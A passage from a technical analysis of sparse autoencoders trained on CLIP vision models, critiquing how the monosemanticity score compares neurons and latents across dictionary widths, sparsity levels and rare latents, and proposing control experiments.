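The script has a disabled option to centre the embeddings, but enabling it would not solve the problem. Centring would remove most of **h** from the formula but leave the small c in place. In the 500-image example, the neuron would then score about 0.00001 and the latent would still score nearly 0.8.

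### What min-max normalisation does to a neuron

The normalisation subtracts a unit's lowest activation and divides by its range. The division has no effect on the MS, since a constant factor cancels between the weighted sum and the sum of the weights. The subtraction is what matters. It makes

c = standard deviation / (mean − minimum)

so c is small whenever the lowest value lies many standard deviations below the mean.

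A latent that is inactive on at least one image has a lowest value of zero, so subtracting that value changes nothing. A neuron's values can be negative, because the released code reads them from the residual stream or the output projection without applying a nonlinear function. The image with the most negative value then gets a weight of zero, and an image with an average value gets about half the maximum weight. In a bell-shaped distribution most images have values near the average, so together they determine the score, even though an average value may well be the least informative one a neuron can take.

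The score depends heavily on a unit's minimum activation. For example, a unit with an activation of 1 on 500 koala images with a mutual similarity of 0.8, and 0 on all other images, scores 0.8. If its activation on a single unrelated image drops from 0 to −4, normalisation assigns 0 to that image, 0.8 to the 49,499 other inactive images, and 1 to the koalas. The koalas now hold only 1.2% of the total weight, and the MS falls from 0.8 to 0.0136. Yet the unit still separates koalas from everything else, and only one of its 50,000 activations has changed. This cannot happen to an SAE latent, because its activation function rules out negative values.

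The treatment of negative values also affects concepts at the low end of a neuron's range. If the 500 most negative images all showed one concept, they would get an average weight of 0.19, and the neuron would score 0.0135. Flipping the neuron's sign would raise the score to 0.0137. Both scores are tiny, but the difference is hard to justify because a neuron's sign is as arbitrary as its axis. A neuron could also respond to one concept with high values and to another with low ones, and the MS would give the second almost no weight.

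So calling a neuron "active on every image" is partly a convention. Setting negative values to zero, as SAEs do for their latents, would make the neuron inactive on half of the images and raise its c² from 0.055 to 2.1. That is still far below 99, the c² of a latent active on 1% of images.

### Is the low score an error?

The low score is arguably right, because a unit that responds to everything isn't selective. In the 500-image example, images of the concept account for only about 7% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The other 93% is variation among unrelated images, and CLIP's later layers receive the neuron's value on those images too. A researcher who labelled the neuron after its strongest images would be describing a small part of its activity.

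Pach and colleagues included every image because units differ in how specialised they are, so no fixed number of top images suits all of them. A cut-off would also hide that some latents, like the polar-bear one, are coherent only in their top images. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show many more of these, including one whose images begin with surgeons and operating rooms and end with shoes and soccer. These latents get a lower MS for the same reason that neurons do.

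Class purity, a different measure, also gives dense units low scores, whether they are neurons or latents. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues computed it as the share of a latent's active images that belong to its most common ImageNet class. A unit active on all 50,000 validation images has a purity of exactly 0.001, because each class has 50 images. For CLIP, the latents of a BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.144, while those of a plain ReLU dictionary averaged 0.002, close to the purity of a unit that is always active. This suggests that the ReLU latents were active on a large share of the images. But purity depends on density by construction, as the MS does, so it cannot settle whether dense units have coherent top images.

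Because the MS rewards narrow activity, a unit can score well by staying inactive on most examples of its concept. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fine-tuned the image classifier ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with and without a training term that raises the MS. They then compared the unit with the eleventh-highest MS in each network. The unit from ordinary fine-tuning was active on 2,837 images of frogs, ships, airplanes and other things. The unit trained for a high MS was active on 73 images, all apparently of horses. CIFAR-10 has at least 1,000 horses in either of its splits, so this unit missed more than 90% of them. This is only one pair of units, but it shows that a unit can have a high MS without detecting its concept reliably.

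An MS of 0.0135 is a fair indication that a CLIP neuron's activity as a whole does not follow one kind of image. It is almost no help in judging whether the images that activate the neuron most strongly share a concept, because the score would still round to 0.01 even if they clearly did. The claim that SAEs separate concepts which neurons mix together depends on those strongest activations, so testing it requires first making the neurons as sparse as the latents, for instance by counting only their highest values as active.

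## Does the gain remain when the dictionary is no wider than the layer?

Most of the gain remains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, some dictionaries have an expansion factor of 1, meaning they have as many latents as the layer has neurons. At CLIP's output projection, the 768 latents of the Matryoshka version score 0.16 on average, about 12 times the neurons' average. This gain over the neurons is about two-thirds of the largest average gain at any width, so extra width is not the main reason the average latent outscores the average neuron. Sparsity could still be the main reason, because only about 20 of the latents are active on an image, while all the neurons are.

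### Best score, average score and number of good units

Suppose a dictionary of 1,000 latents has 100 with an MS above 0.5, and the scores in a dictionary of 10,000 latents come from the same distribution. The average is the same, but about 1,000 latents in the wider dictionary score above 0.5. Its best score is very probably higher too, although its typical latent is no easier to interpret. If only 5% of the wider dictionary's latents score above 0.5, its average will probably be lower, but it will still have 500 latents above 0.5 instead of 100.

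The average score matters when inspecting latents at random, but the number of good latents matters more when looking for one that matches a particular concept. The best score describes a single latent, so it is the least useful of the three for comparing dictionaries.

### Why the best of many units scores higher

If 768 scores and 49,152 scores are all drawn independently from the same distribution, each of the 49,920 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The probability that the larger group contains the highest score is therefore 49,152 / 49,920, or 98.5%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

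The size of the difference does depend on the shape. For a bell curve, the expected maximum lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for 768 draws and about 4.2 for 49,152. The equal-width Matryoshka dictionary on the output projection has a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.17, which gives

- 768 draws: 0.16 + 3.2 × 0.17 ≈ 0.70
- 49,152 draws: 0.16 + 4.2 × 0.17 ≈ 0.87

The actual best score rises from 0.82 in the narrow dictionary to 1.00 in the wide one, about as much as extra draws from a bell curve alone would produce. The match is this close partly by luck, because the actual scores do not follow a bell curve. The lowest score in the narrow dictionary is 0.01, which is less than one standard deviation below the mean. Even so, the rise in the best score is not evidence that wider dictionaries separate concepts better.

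Extra draws cannot explain the gap between latents and neurons, however. The scores of the output projection's neurons have a standard deviation of only 0.0002, so if they were normally distributed, the best of 49,152 such neurons would score about 0.0143. In the least successful of the 60 dictionaries, the best latent still scores 0.57.

### Scores by expansion factor

The table gives scores, computed with DINOv2, for the Matryoshka dictionaries that Pach and colleagues trained. The widths are a third larger in layer 11 because that layer has 1,024 neurons.

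| Expansion factor | Latents, output projection | Average activation frequency | Best MS, output projection | Average MS, output projection | Best MS, layer 11 | Average MS, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 2.6% | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 1.3% | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 3,072 | 0.64% | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 0.32% | 0.93 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
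| 16 | 12,288 | 0.16% | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 49,152 | 0.046% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

At the output projection, the average peaks at an expansion factor of 4 and then falls, until the widest dictionary scores below the narrowest. BatchTopK scores similarly rise from 0.12 to 0.19, then fall to 0.13. The best score mostly rises with width, but in layer 11 it reaches 1.00 at an expansion factor of 8 and drops to 0.89 at 16, which shows how much a maximum depends on one unusual latent.

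Layer 11 also shows that a dictionary's best score is a poor guide to the rest of its latents. At equal width, the best latent in layer 11 scores slightly higher than the best at the output projection (0.84 against 0.82), but the layer's average is less than a third of the output projection's. The average gain over the neurons in layer 11 is only about 0.04, and about 0.02 for BatchTopK.

Since L0 stays near 20, activation frequency falls by a factor of almost 60 from the top of the table to the bottom. The rise in the average score up to an expansion factor of 4 could therefore come from rarer activation instead of extra room for concepts. But frequency can't fully explain the scores either, because the average falls beyond a factor of 4 even though activation keeps getting rarer.

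Pach and colleagues also plot the scores of all latents from highest to lowest, first against rank divided by dictionary width, then against raw rank. The first plot compares equal shares of each dictionary, such as the top 10%. As with the averages, scores rise up to an expansion factor of 4 and then fall, and the widest dictionary scores below the one as wide as the layer. The second plot compares equal numbers of latents, such as the best 500. Here wider dictionaries score higher, so more latents exceed any given threshold as width grows.

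Both plots are correct, and they don't conflict because they measure different things. Going from an expansion factor of 4 to 64 multiplies the number of latents by 16, so the number of good latents would grow even if their share fell by a factor of ten. The wider dictionary still describes each image with about 20 active latents, as the narrow one does, but they come from a larger set.

### What the equal-width dictionary rules out

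About 90% of the latents in the equal-width Matryoshka dictionary score higher than the original neurons. Pach and colleagues take this as proof that the sparse reconstruction objective "inherently induces a better separation of concepts between neurons".

The first half of the inference is correct, because with 768 neurons and 768 latents, neither the best-of-many effect nor extra room for concepts can produce the difference. The same is true at the other four places in CLIP, where the average latent at equal width scores between 0.03 and 0.17, compared with 0.0135 for the neurons.

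The second half does not follow yet, because the experiment equalized the number of units but not the number active on each image. The average latent in this dictionary is active on 2.6% of images, or about 1,300 of the 50,000 in the validation set, while the neurons are active on all of them, a 38-fold difference. That density alone is enough to keep the neurons' MS near 0.0135.

The 90% figure should also be compared with a chance level somewhere below 50%, not with zero. A latent active on 1,300 randomly chosen images would have the same expected score as a neuron, so chance would put a good part of such latents, perhaps nearly half, above the neurons. The remaining 10%, about 75 of the 768 latents, do no better than arbitrary pairs of images. The average of 0.16 is stronger evidence than the 90%, because many latents must score far above arbitrary pairs to produce it.

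The dictionary with 768 latents, no wider than the layer, gets two-thirds of the largest gain. It should have gained little if CLIP's neurons scored low mainly because of superposition, meaning that the layer has too few dimensions for its features. The result fits the simpler possibility that many of CLIP's features lie along directions other than the coordinate axes. This evidence is weak because a dictionary of this size may just pick the 768 most useful of many thousands of directions. The dictionary also leaves a third of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 22% at an expansion factor of 64.

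### Controls for width

An expansion factor of 1 is the most direct control, but it requires training another dictionary. With an existing wide dictionary, one can instead repeatedly draw 768 latents at random and record their best and average scores. The average stays the same apart from sampling noise. The best score falls, because a random 768 of the 49,152 latents include the top one in only 1 of 64 draws on average, and the best latent in a draw ranks about 64th in the whole dictionary on average. Anyone with the full ranking can therefore get a good estimate of the best score in a draw by reading off the 64th score, without sampling.

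The sample has to be random, particularly for Matryoshka dictionaries, where the first 768 of 49,152 latents would all come from the first of the ordered groups. In the dictionary that Pach and colleagues trained on iNaturalist, the average MS rises from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last, and the best score rises from 0.11 to 0.76. They cite both trends as evidence that the last group holds the most specialised latents. The first group has 3 latents and the last has 1,177, so part of the rise in the best score is again the best-of-many effect, which doesn't affect the averages.

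Quantiles are another option, since the median, or the score that the top 10% exceed, does not grow just because a dictionary has more latents. However, adding poor latents lowers a quantile even if the dictionary keeps every good one. Quantiles and averages also depend on which latents one counts. *ELROND* (2026) includes a width sweep on gradients from an image-generating diffusion model, with 32 active latents per input. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the number active on at least one of 50,000 inputs grew only from 1,497 to 9,228. The widest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but only about 6 times as many that could score highly. This may not hold for CLIP, where nearly all latents in the Matryoshka dictionary with expansion factor 16 were in use.

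None of these controls removes luck from the best score. One way to remove it is to pick the best latent on half of the images and score it on the other half. A selective latent would keep most of its score, while one that ranked first because of a few lucky image pairs would score lower.

### Duplicate latents

Counting the latents above a threshold overstates the number of concepts if several latents respond to the same thing. Pach and colleagues checked 12,288 latents for overlap and found that only about 16,000 of the 75 million pairs shared any of their top 16 images. They conclude that the learned concepts are highly unique.

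The number at first appears to support them, because the latents overlap hardly more than random sets would. Two random sets of 16 images out of 1.28 million have about a 0.02% chance of sharing an image, which would give roughly 15,000 pairs that share one.

But a dictionary full of near-duplicates could give a similar number. Suppose each latent responds to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with about 12 latents per class, and its 16 strongest images are chosen at random from the roughly 1,300 in that class. About 69,000 pairs of latents would then share a class, and about 12,700 of those pairs (18%) would share an image. The check therefore doesn't distinguish this dictionary from one in which every latent has its own concept.

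Exact copies are unlikely, since two copies of a latent would respond most strongly to the same images. Only 20 pairs had a Jaccard index for these images (shared images divided by all images in either set) above 0.5, which requires at least 11 images in common. Comparing the latents' directions, or all the images on which they are active, would test for near-copies. The average similarity over all pairs of directions is not sensitive enough for this. Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.002 to 0.003 between the decoder directions of their dictionaries with 6,144 latents, and ten near-copies of every latent would raise that average by only 0.0016.

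The same team also tried to count concepts directly by giving each latent the word whose CLIP embedding was closest to its direction and keeping only the matches that passed a validation step. One Matryoshka dictionary with 6,144 latents yielded 140 valid concepts, about 2% of its width. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any concept that no single word in the vocabulary describes. Still, the number of latents is a poor estimate of the number of nameable concepts.

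### Other width sweeps on vision models

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained dictionaries with 128 to 4,096 latents on embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2. If their CLIP embeddings have the usual 768 dimensions, half of these widths are narrower than the layer. Most of the dictionaries use K = 32. The images come from CUB, which contains bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes such as a striped belly, and COCO, which contains everyday scenes with labelled objects.

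For each attribute, the team searched for the latent, or group of up to three latents, that predicted it with the highest F1 score. This score is high only if most of the images that activate the latents have the attribute and most of the images with the attribute activate them. The search is subject to the best-of-many effect, which the team found even in dictionaries with random, untrained weights, as these matched the attributes better when they were larger. The team therefore subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary from that of the trained one.

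On the bird photographs, the adjusted CLIP scores peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK, 256 for Matryoshka and 2,048 for TopK. On COCO, the scores for BatchTopK and Matryoshka stayed level or kept rising with width. Subtracting the chance score may penalize wide dictionaries too much. If a trained latent matches an attribute with an F1 of 0.6, chance matches around 0.2 do not raise the score, but the adjustment still subtracts 0.2.

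A second test by Klotz and colleagues is less open to this objection. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute or object, then checked whether the latents matched to it on the original photographs switched on or off with it. A latent that matched by chance would not be expected to react to the edit, and untrained dictionaries scored near zero. For TopK on the bird pictures, the score on this test peaked early and then fell sharply as the dictionary grew, even while the matching score was still rising. On COCO, scores for BatchTopK and TopK declined beyond roughly 512 to 1,024 latents, but Matryoshka improved up to 2,048. The team recommends moderate widths. They didn't test CLIP's own neurons, so their results don't show whether a dictionary beats the layer.

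Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, compared expansion factors of 2, 4 and 8 on CLIP and two other models. They trained a linear classifier on the latents, deleted the latents with the largest weights for a class, and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. For DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, accuracy fell most in dictionaries with low expansion factors and few active latents. This suggests that wider dictionaries spread a class over more latents, which would raise the count of good latents without adding concepts. For CLIP, they report this pattern for the number of active latents but not for the expansion factor.

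All of these sweeps change activation frequency along with width. With K = 32, going from 128 to 4,096 latents lowers the average frequency from 25% to 0.8%. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which varies both L0 and expansion factor, recommends considering this average frequency alongside L0 when comparing dictionaries. According to the paper, width "supplies candidates", and their usefulness depends on their directions and on which are active together.

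Equal-width comparisons with neurons are still rare. The narrowest CLIP dictionaries from Zaigrajew and colleagues are 8 times as wide as the layer, and the public CLIP dictionaries that Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prisma* all have 49,152 latents for a layer of width 768. Random subsets of 768 latents from those public dictionaries would at least allow a fair comparison of best scores, and this could be done at every layer of a second CLIP model without new training.

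## How much of the gain comes from the sparsity level?

In dictionaries of equal width, the average latent scores 0.07 when about 50 latents are active on each image and 0.37 when about one is. CLIP's neurons average 0.0135, so the gain over them is about six times larger in the sparser dictionary. Width has a smaller effect. At the output projection, Matryoshka dictionaries with K = 20 average between 0.13 and 0.23 across all expansion factors. But a sparser dictionary also captures less of each image. Nobody seems to have tested how CLIP's neurons would score at the same sparsity.

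### Two ways to make a latent rarer

Since the average activation frequency of a dictionary is L0 / width, a set of N images gives

images per average latent = N × L0 / width

Halving K lowers the average number of images that activate each latent as much as doubling the width does. In the equal-width dictionary with K = 20, either change would lower it from about 1,300 of the 50,000 validation images to about 650.

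Pach and colleagues varied K in Matryoshka dictionaries on the output projection and scored them with DINOv2. The last two columns give the formula's results for two possible widths.

| K | L0 | R² | Average MS | Best MS | Images per average latent, 768 latents | Images per average latent, 12,288 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 | 59 | 4 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 | 645 | 40 |
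| 20 | 20.0 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 | 1,302 | 81 |
| 50 | 50.1 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 | 3,262 | 204 |

R² is the share of the variance in CLIP's activations that the dictionary explains.

There are two columns because the width is in doubt. The caption of the published table gives an expansion factor of 16, or 12,288 latents, but this is almost certainly wrong. The K = 20 row has an R² of 66.8%, an average MS of 0.16 and a best MS of 0.82. In the paper's other tables, the dictionary with an expansion factor of 1 has these same figures, as well as the same L0 and lowest score, while the dictionary with an expansion factor of 16 has an R² of 77.6%, an average MS of 0.19 and a best MS of 0.91. The rest of this section therefore assumes 768 latents.

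The error matters most at K = 1. An average of 59 images gives about 1,700 pairs to compare, but 4 images give only 6, which is too few for a reliable score.

Dictionaries with different widths and values of K can have similar average activation frequencies. At an average frequency of 1.3%, their MS is nearly the same, averaging 0.19 for 768 latents with K = 10 and 0.20 for 1,536 latents with K = 20. The difference is much larger at lower frequencies. With 768 latents and K = 1, the average frequency is 0.12% and the average MS is 0.37. With 12,288 latents and K = 20, the frequency is similar, at 0.16%, but the average MS is only 0.19. Average frequency therefore can't be the whole explanation, but latents within each dictionary vary in frequency, so only a unit-by-unit match would settle the question.

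The score at K = 1 is probably high partly because the MS measures the similarity of whole images. If an image activates only one latent, that latent has to represent the whole picture, and pictures that are alike as a whole have similar DINOv2 embeddings. With twenty active latents, some can represent a single aspect, such as stripes. A latent that responded to everything striped and nothing else would be perfectly selective, but the latent would get a low MS because zebras, striped shirts and crosswalks don't look much alike. Some of the advantage of a small K may therefore come from how the MS measures similarity.

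### One latent per image is nearly a clustering

At K = 1, an SAE does almost the same thing as k-means, the standard clustering method. K-means places k centres so that the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre is as small as possible. An SAE with one active latent also assigns each image to one unit, the latent with the largest value of w·u. Here u = v − b is the image's centred activation vector and w is the latent's row of the encoder matrix. Since

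‖u − w‖² − ‖w‖² = ‖u‖² − 2w·u

and ‖u‖² is the same for every latent, the largest w·u belongs to the latent with the smallest ‖u − w‖² − ‖w‖². If all the rows have the same length, this is simply the latent whose w is nearest to u, as in k-means. If they differ in length, ‖w‖² acts as a head start for the longer rows.

Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, prove a general version of this for any K. The regions in which a TopK SAE uses the same K latents form a power diagram of order K, which for K = 1 has one region per latent. The reconstructions still differ, because k-means replaces every image in a cluster with the centre, while an SAE can also scale the latent's direction up or down. In their small test on 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters, TopK SAEs had a lower error than k-means but a higher error than k-means with a separate principal component for each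 cluster.

Pach's K = 1 dictionary is not an exact clustering, because BatchTopK can give one image several active latents and another none. Its L0 of 0.9 means that at least about a tenth of the validation images have no active latents. The dictionary also differs from a clustering because the Matryoshka loss trains the first 48 latents to reconstruct the images without the other 720.

With 768 clusters, plain k-means would put an average of 65 of the 50,000 images in each cluster, close to the 59 that activate the average latent at K = 1 and to the 50 in each ImageNet class. An average MS near 0.37 seems plausible for k-means, but nobody appears to have published one. Pach and colleagues mention comparisons with other forms of dictionary learning as a possible extension of their work. A fair test would use each image's projection onto its cluster's centre as its activation, rather than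 1, because the MS gives less weight to images that activate a latent weakly.

If k-means did reach 0.37, it would score more than twice as high as the K = 20 dictionary, even though it only sorts images into groups and cannot describe an image as a combination of concepts. A high average MS would then be poor evidence that a dictionary had separated the parts of CLIP's representation.

### The cost in reconstruction

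The K = 1 dictionary leaves more than two-thirds of the variance unexplained. Raising K from 1 to 10 adds 29 percentage points to R², while going from 20 to 50 adds only 8. Pach and colleagues chose K = 20 for their other dictionaries as a compromise between R² and MS.

Selectivity should be compared at a stated R², because a dictionary can improve its score by encoding less information. In an extreme case, each of 768 latents could respond only to two nearly identical photographs. The average MS would be close to 1, but the dictionary would reconstruct almost nothing.

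*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) points out that researchers often use L0 as a proxy for interpretability, on the principle that the more concise of two explanations is better, all else being equal. But all else is not equal when R² differs. L0 is also an incomplete measure of conciseness. Specifying which 20 latents are active takes about 130 bits when there are 768 latents and about 211 bits when there are 12,288.

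The published figures allow one rough comparison at equal R². Three dictionaries on the output projection explain between 74% and 75% of the variance:

| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | R² | Average activation frequency | Average MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, K = 50 | 768 | 50.1 | 74.9% | 6.5% | 0.07 |
| BatchTopK, K = 20 | 1,536 | 19.9 | 74.6% | 1.3% | 0.17 |
| Matryoshka, K = 20 | 3,072 | 19.8 | 74.1% | 0.64% | 0.23 |

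At a fixed R², the widest of the three dictionaries scores about three times as high as the narrowest. Width therefore matters more than it does at a fixed K, because a wider dictionary can explain the same variance with fewer active latents. But the average latent in the widest dictionary is also active a tenth as often as in the narrowest, so this comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of width.

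All three leave about a quarter of the variance unexplained. A nearly full reconstruction takes many more active latents. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with 6,144 latents on CLIP embeddings and found that 17.2% of the variance remained unexplained with k = 64 and 1.1% with k = 256. They did not report the MS, so it is unclear how much more selective than neurons the latents would be in a dictionary that captured nearly all of the layer's variance.

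### Giving the neurons the same L0

A direct way to test the effect of sparsity is to impose it on the neurons:

1. Standardise each neuron by subtracting its mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a few neurons with unusually large values could be among the top K on nearly every image.
2. On each validation image, keep the K largest standardised values and set the rest to zero.
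3. Compute each neuron's MS from the values that remain.

With K = 20, the average neuron at the output projection would be active on 2.6% of images, the same as the average latent in the equal-width dictionary. For a neuron with that frequency, c², which measures how unevenly activation is spread over the images, would rise from about 0.055 to at least 37. Its score would then no longer have to be close to the average similarity of all pairs.

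If the neurons then averaged about 0.16, sparsity alone would explain the equal-width dictionary's whole gain, and the SAE's learned directions would add nothing to selectivity. If the neurons stayed near 0.0135, even the images on which a neuron stands out most would have little in common. For a score s in between, sparsity alone would explain a fraction (s − 0.0135) / (0.16 − 0.0135) of the gain, which is about 25% for a score of 0.05.

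Even if the scores were equal, the SAE would be far better at reconstruction. If the neurons' activations are normally distributed, the 20 largest of 768 standardised values account for about 14% of the variance, compared with an R² of 66.8% for the SAE.

This version of the control leaves out concepts at the low end of a neuron's range. Splitting each neuron into two units, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, would include them. That makes 1,536 units, so the right comparison would be a dictionary with an expansion factor of 2.

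The control should use the L0 measured at test time, which can differ from the K used in training. Among the dictionaries trained with K = 20, the difference is largest at an expansion factor of 64, where L0 is 25.1. It is much larger for some other dictionaries. The TopK dictionary that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained with k = 64 has 95% zeros on ImageNet, or about 307 active latents per image, probably because they dropped the TopK step at test time. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) deliberately kept somewhat more than k units at test time because this slightly improved classification. BatchTopK also lets L0 vary between images, so a stricter control would keep as many neurons on each image as the SAE has active latents on that image.

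No one appears to have published this control for CLIP, but Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran a similar one on two language models. They kept only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token (a word or piece of a word). A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote a description of each unit from 40 text examples and, in a separate step, used the description to predict where the unit was active. In the detection test, it had to pick out the passages that activate the unit. In the fuzzing test, it had to judge whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activate the unit. The table gives median scores. Random descriptions score 0.51 on both tests.

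| Units | Fuzzing, Gemma 2 9B | Detection, Gemma 2 9B | Fuzzing, Llama 3.1 8B | Detection, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Latents of the widest SAE | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

In Gemma, the top 32 neurons achieve 44% of the SAE's margin over random descriptions on fuzzing and 35% on detection. In Llama, they achieve 13% and 6%. Sparsity therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the SAE's advantage in language models.

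These figures may understate what sparse neurons can do. The Gemma SAE has 131,072 latents, far more than the number of neurons in a layer of the model, so even with a similar number of active units per token, each neuron is active much more often than a typical latent. On CLIP, a comparison using the equal-width dictionary could match the number of units, L0 and average activation frequency at once.

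The CLIP experiment would also take little compute. Pach and colleagues have released the weights of their dictionaries, so the remaining steps are to run CLIP on ImageNet, standardise the neurons and score them. The activation file planned for their human study would not be enough, because it covers only the neurons sampled for that study, and finding the top 20 neurons on an image requires all 768. The same CLIP activations could also be used to compute the missing k-means score.

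## What do dead and very rarely active latents do to the results?

Very rarely active latents make the best and worst scores of a wide dictionary unreliable, because those scores can depend on two or three images. These latents probably lower the average score, since a latent that is active on a few unrelated images is expected to score as low as a neuron. Dead latents change the average only if they are counted as zeros. In a worked example below, the same dictionary's average ranges from 0.16 to 0.37, depending on the rule for counting latents.

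### Scores based on a handful of images

The MS of a latent that is active on m images depends on m(m − 1)/2 pairs. If the latent is active on only one image, there are no pairs, so Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues set the score to 0, as they do for a dead latent. If it is active on two images, the only pair has weight r and similarity s, so the score is rs/r = s, however strongly the latent responds to either image.

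If the m images are drawn at random, the expected score is still the average similarity of all pairs, but the scores vary more when m is small. With DINOv2, the mean embedding has a small norm, so the similarities of different pairs should be nearly uncorrelated. The standard deviation of the score is then roughly that of a single pair divided by the square root of the number of pairs. The table is based on a standard deviation of 0.1 for a single pair and equal activation on all m images.

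| Active images | Pairs | Standard deviation of the score | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.100 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.058 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.032 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.015 | −0.11 |
| 23 | 253 | 0.006 | −0.05 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 0.002 | −0.01 |

The last column follows from the exact formula for the MS, (‖**h** + c**r**‖² − ε) / (1 − ε). A squared length cannot be negative, so the score cannot fall below −ε / (1 − ε). This equals −1 / (n − 1), where n = 1/ε is the effective number of images.

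High scores are more common than a bell curve would suggest, because a few pairs of images are very similar. Two random images from ImageNet's validation set belong to the same class about once in 1,000 draws. Among 10,000 latents that are each active on two random images, about ten would have two images of the same class, and most of these would look highly selective. With three images, it is about three times as likely that two share a class, but one pair with a similarity of 0.8 would raise the score to only about 0.28.

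### The best and worst scores in the widest dictionaries

In the widest dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which have an expansion factor of 64, the average latent is active on about 23 of the 50,000 validation images at the output projection and on 16 to 19 in the four residual stream layers (L0 divided by width, times 50,000). Chance has little effect on a score based on 23 images, but many latents may be active on far fewer, because a few frequent latents may account for most of the activity. If a tenth of the latents produced nine tenths of the activations, the rest would be active on only about 2.5 images on average.

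Pach and colleagues don't report how many latents are dead or ultra-rare on the validation images. At least some latents must depend on very few images, because the worst scores are clearly negative, which is impossible with many images. The table applies this lower limit to the Matryoshka dictionaries on the output projection.

| Expansion factor | Images per average latent | Worst MS | Most effective images the worst latent can have |
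|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,302 | 0.01 | no limit |
| 2 | 648 | 0.01 | no limit |
| 4 | 322 | −0.03 | 34 |
| 8 | 162 | −0.05 | 21 |
| 16 | 82 | −0.07 | 15 |
| 64 | 23 | −0.12 | 9 |

Across the ten widest dictionaries, the worst scores range from −0.10, which is possible with at most about 11 effective images, to −0.14, which is possible with at most about 8. The real numbers are probably smaller, since eight images could score that low only if their embeddings cancelled out exactly. Such a latent may be weakly active on other images, but those images hardly affect its score.

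The best score in all ten dictionaries rounds to 1.00, so it is at least 0.995, whereas the latent that responds to close-ups of koalas scores 0.9. For a score to be this high, nearly all the weight must fall on pairs with almost identical embeddings. The most likely explanation is a latent that is active on two near-identical photographs, such as two copies of the same picture. CLIP gives such photographs almost the same activation vector, so nearly any unit that is active on one will be active on the other, whatever it has learned. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have checked which images produced these scores.

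The results with the second reference encoder support the near-duplicate explanation. With DINOv2, 12 of the 60 dictionaries have a best score of 1.00: the ten widest, the Matryoshka dictionary with expansion factor 8 on layer 11, and the one with expansion factor 16 on layer 22. With CLIP ViT-B, the same 12 dictionaries, and only those, reach 1.00. Both encoders should give two copies of one photograph a similarity score near 1.00, whereas their scores for photographs of two different koalas can differ. Near-duplicates would also explain why the best score in layer 11 falls from 1.00 to 0.89 when the width doubles, since only the narrower dictionary may happen to have a latent that activates on near-duplicates.

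This problem adds to the advantage that wide dictionaries already have in best score because they contain more latents. The dictionaries' weights are public, so it would be easy to check by listing the active images of every latent that scores at least 0.995, then finding the best score among latents with at least 16 active validation images.

### How rare latents can lower the average

At the output projection, the average score of the Matryoshka dictionaries falls from 0.23 at an expansion factor of 4 to 0.13 at 64. Rarely active latents that respond to unrelated images could cause a fall this large. If 46% of the latents in the widest dictionary scored 0.0135 and the rest averaged 0.23, the overall average would be 0.13. We can't tell whether this happened without the activation frequency of each latent.

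An early SAE for CLIP, from 2024, shows that a dictionary can contain many very rarely active latents. It was trained on class tokens from ImageNet images, taken from the residual stream in a late layer of a large CLIP vision transformer. An average of 26 latents were active on each image, and none was dead over 524,288 images, but the vast majority belonged to an ultra-low-frequency cluster. The images that activated a latent in this cluster came from a seemingly random mix of classes.

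The latents in the cluster also had nearly parallel encoder vectors, so they tended to be active together and behaved much like copies of a single latent. In a retrained dictionary a quarter of the size, one image activated 6,458 latents, or 39% of the total, even though the average was again about 26. Such copies make an average score less reliable because it no longer combines thousands of independent scores. If the copies are active on the same few images, they all get nearly the same score, and chance differences in those images raise or lower all their scores together.

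That dictionary used an older training method that penalizes the sum of the latents' values, so BatchTopK dictionaries may have fewer latents of this kind. They are usually trained with an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. But in the CLIP training that *Beyond Semantics* (2026) describes, a latent is marked as dead only after a set number of steps without activity, so a latent that activates even once in that period counts as alive. A dictionary can therefore have no dead latents but still have thousands of ultra-rare ones.

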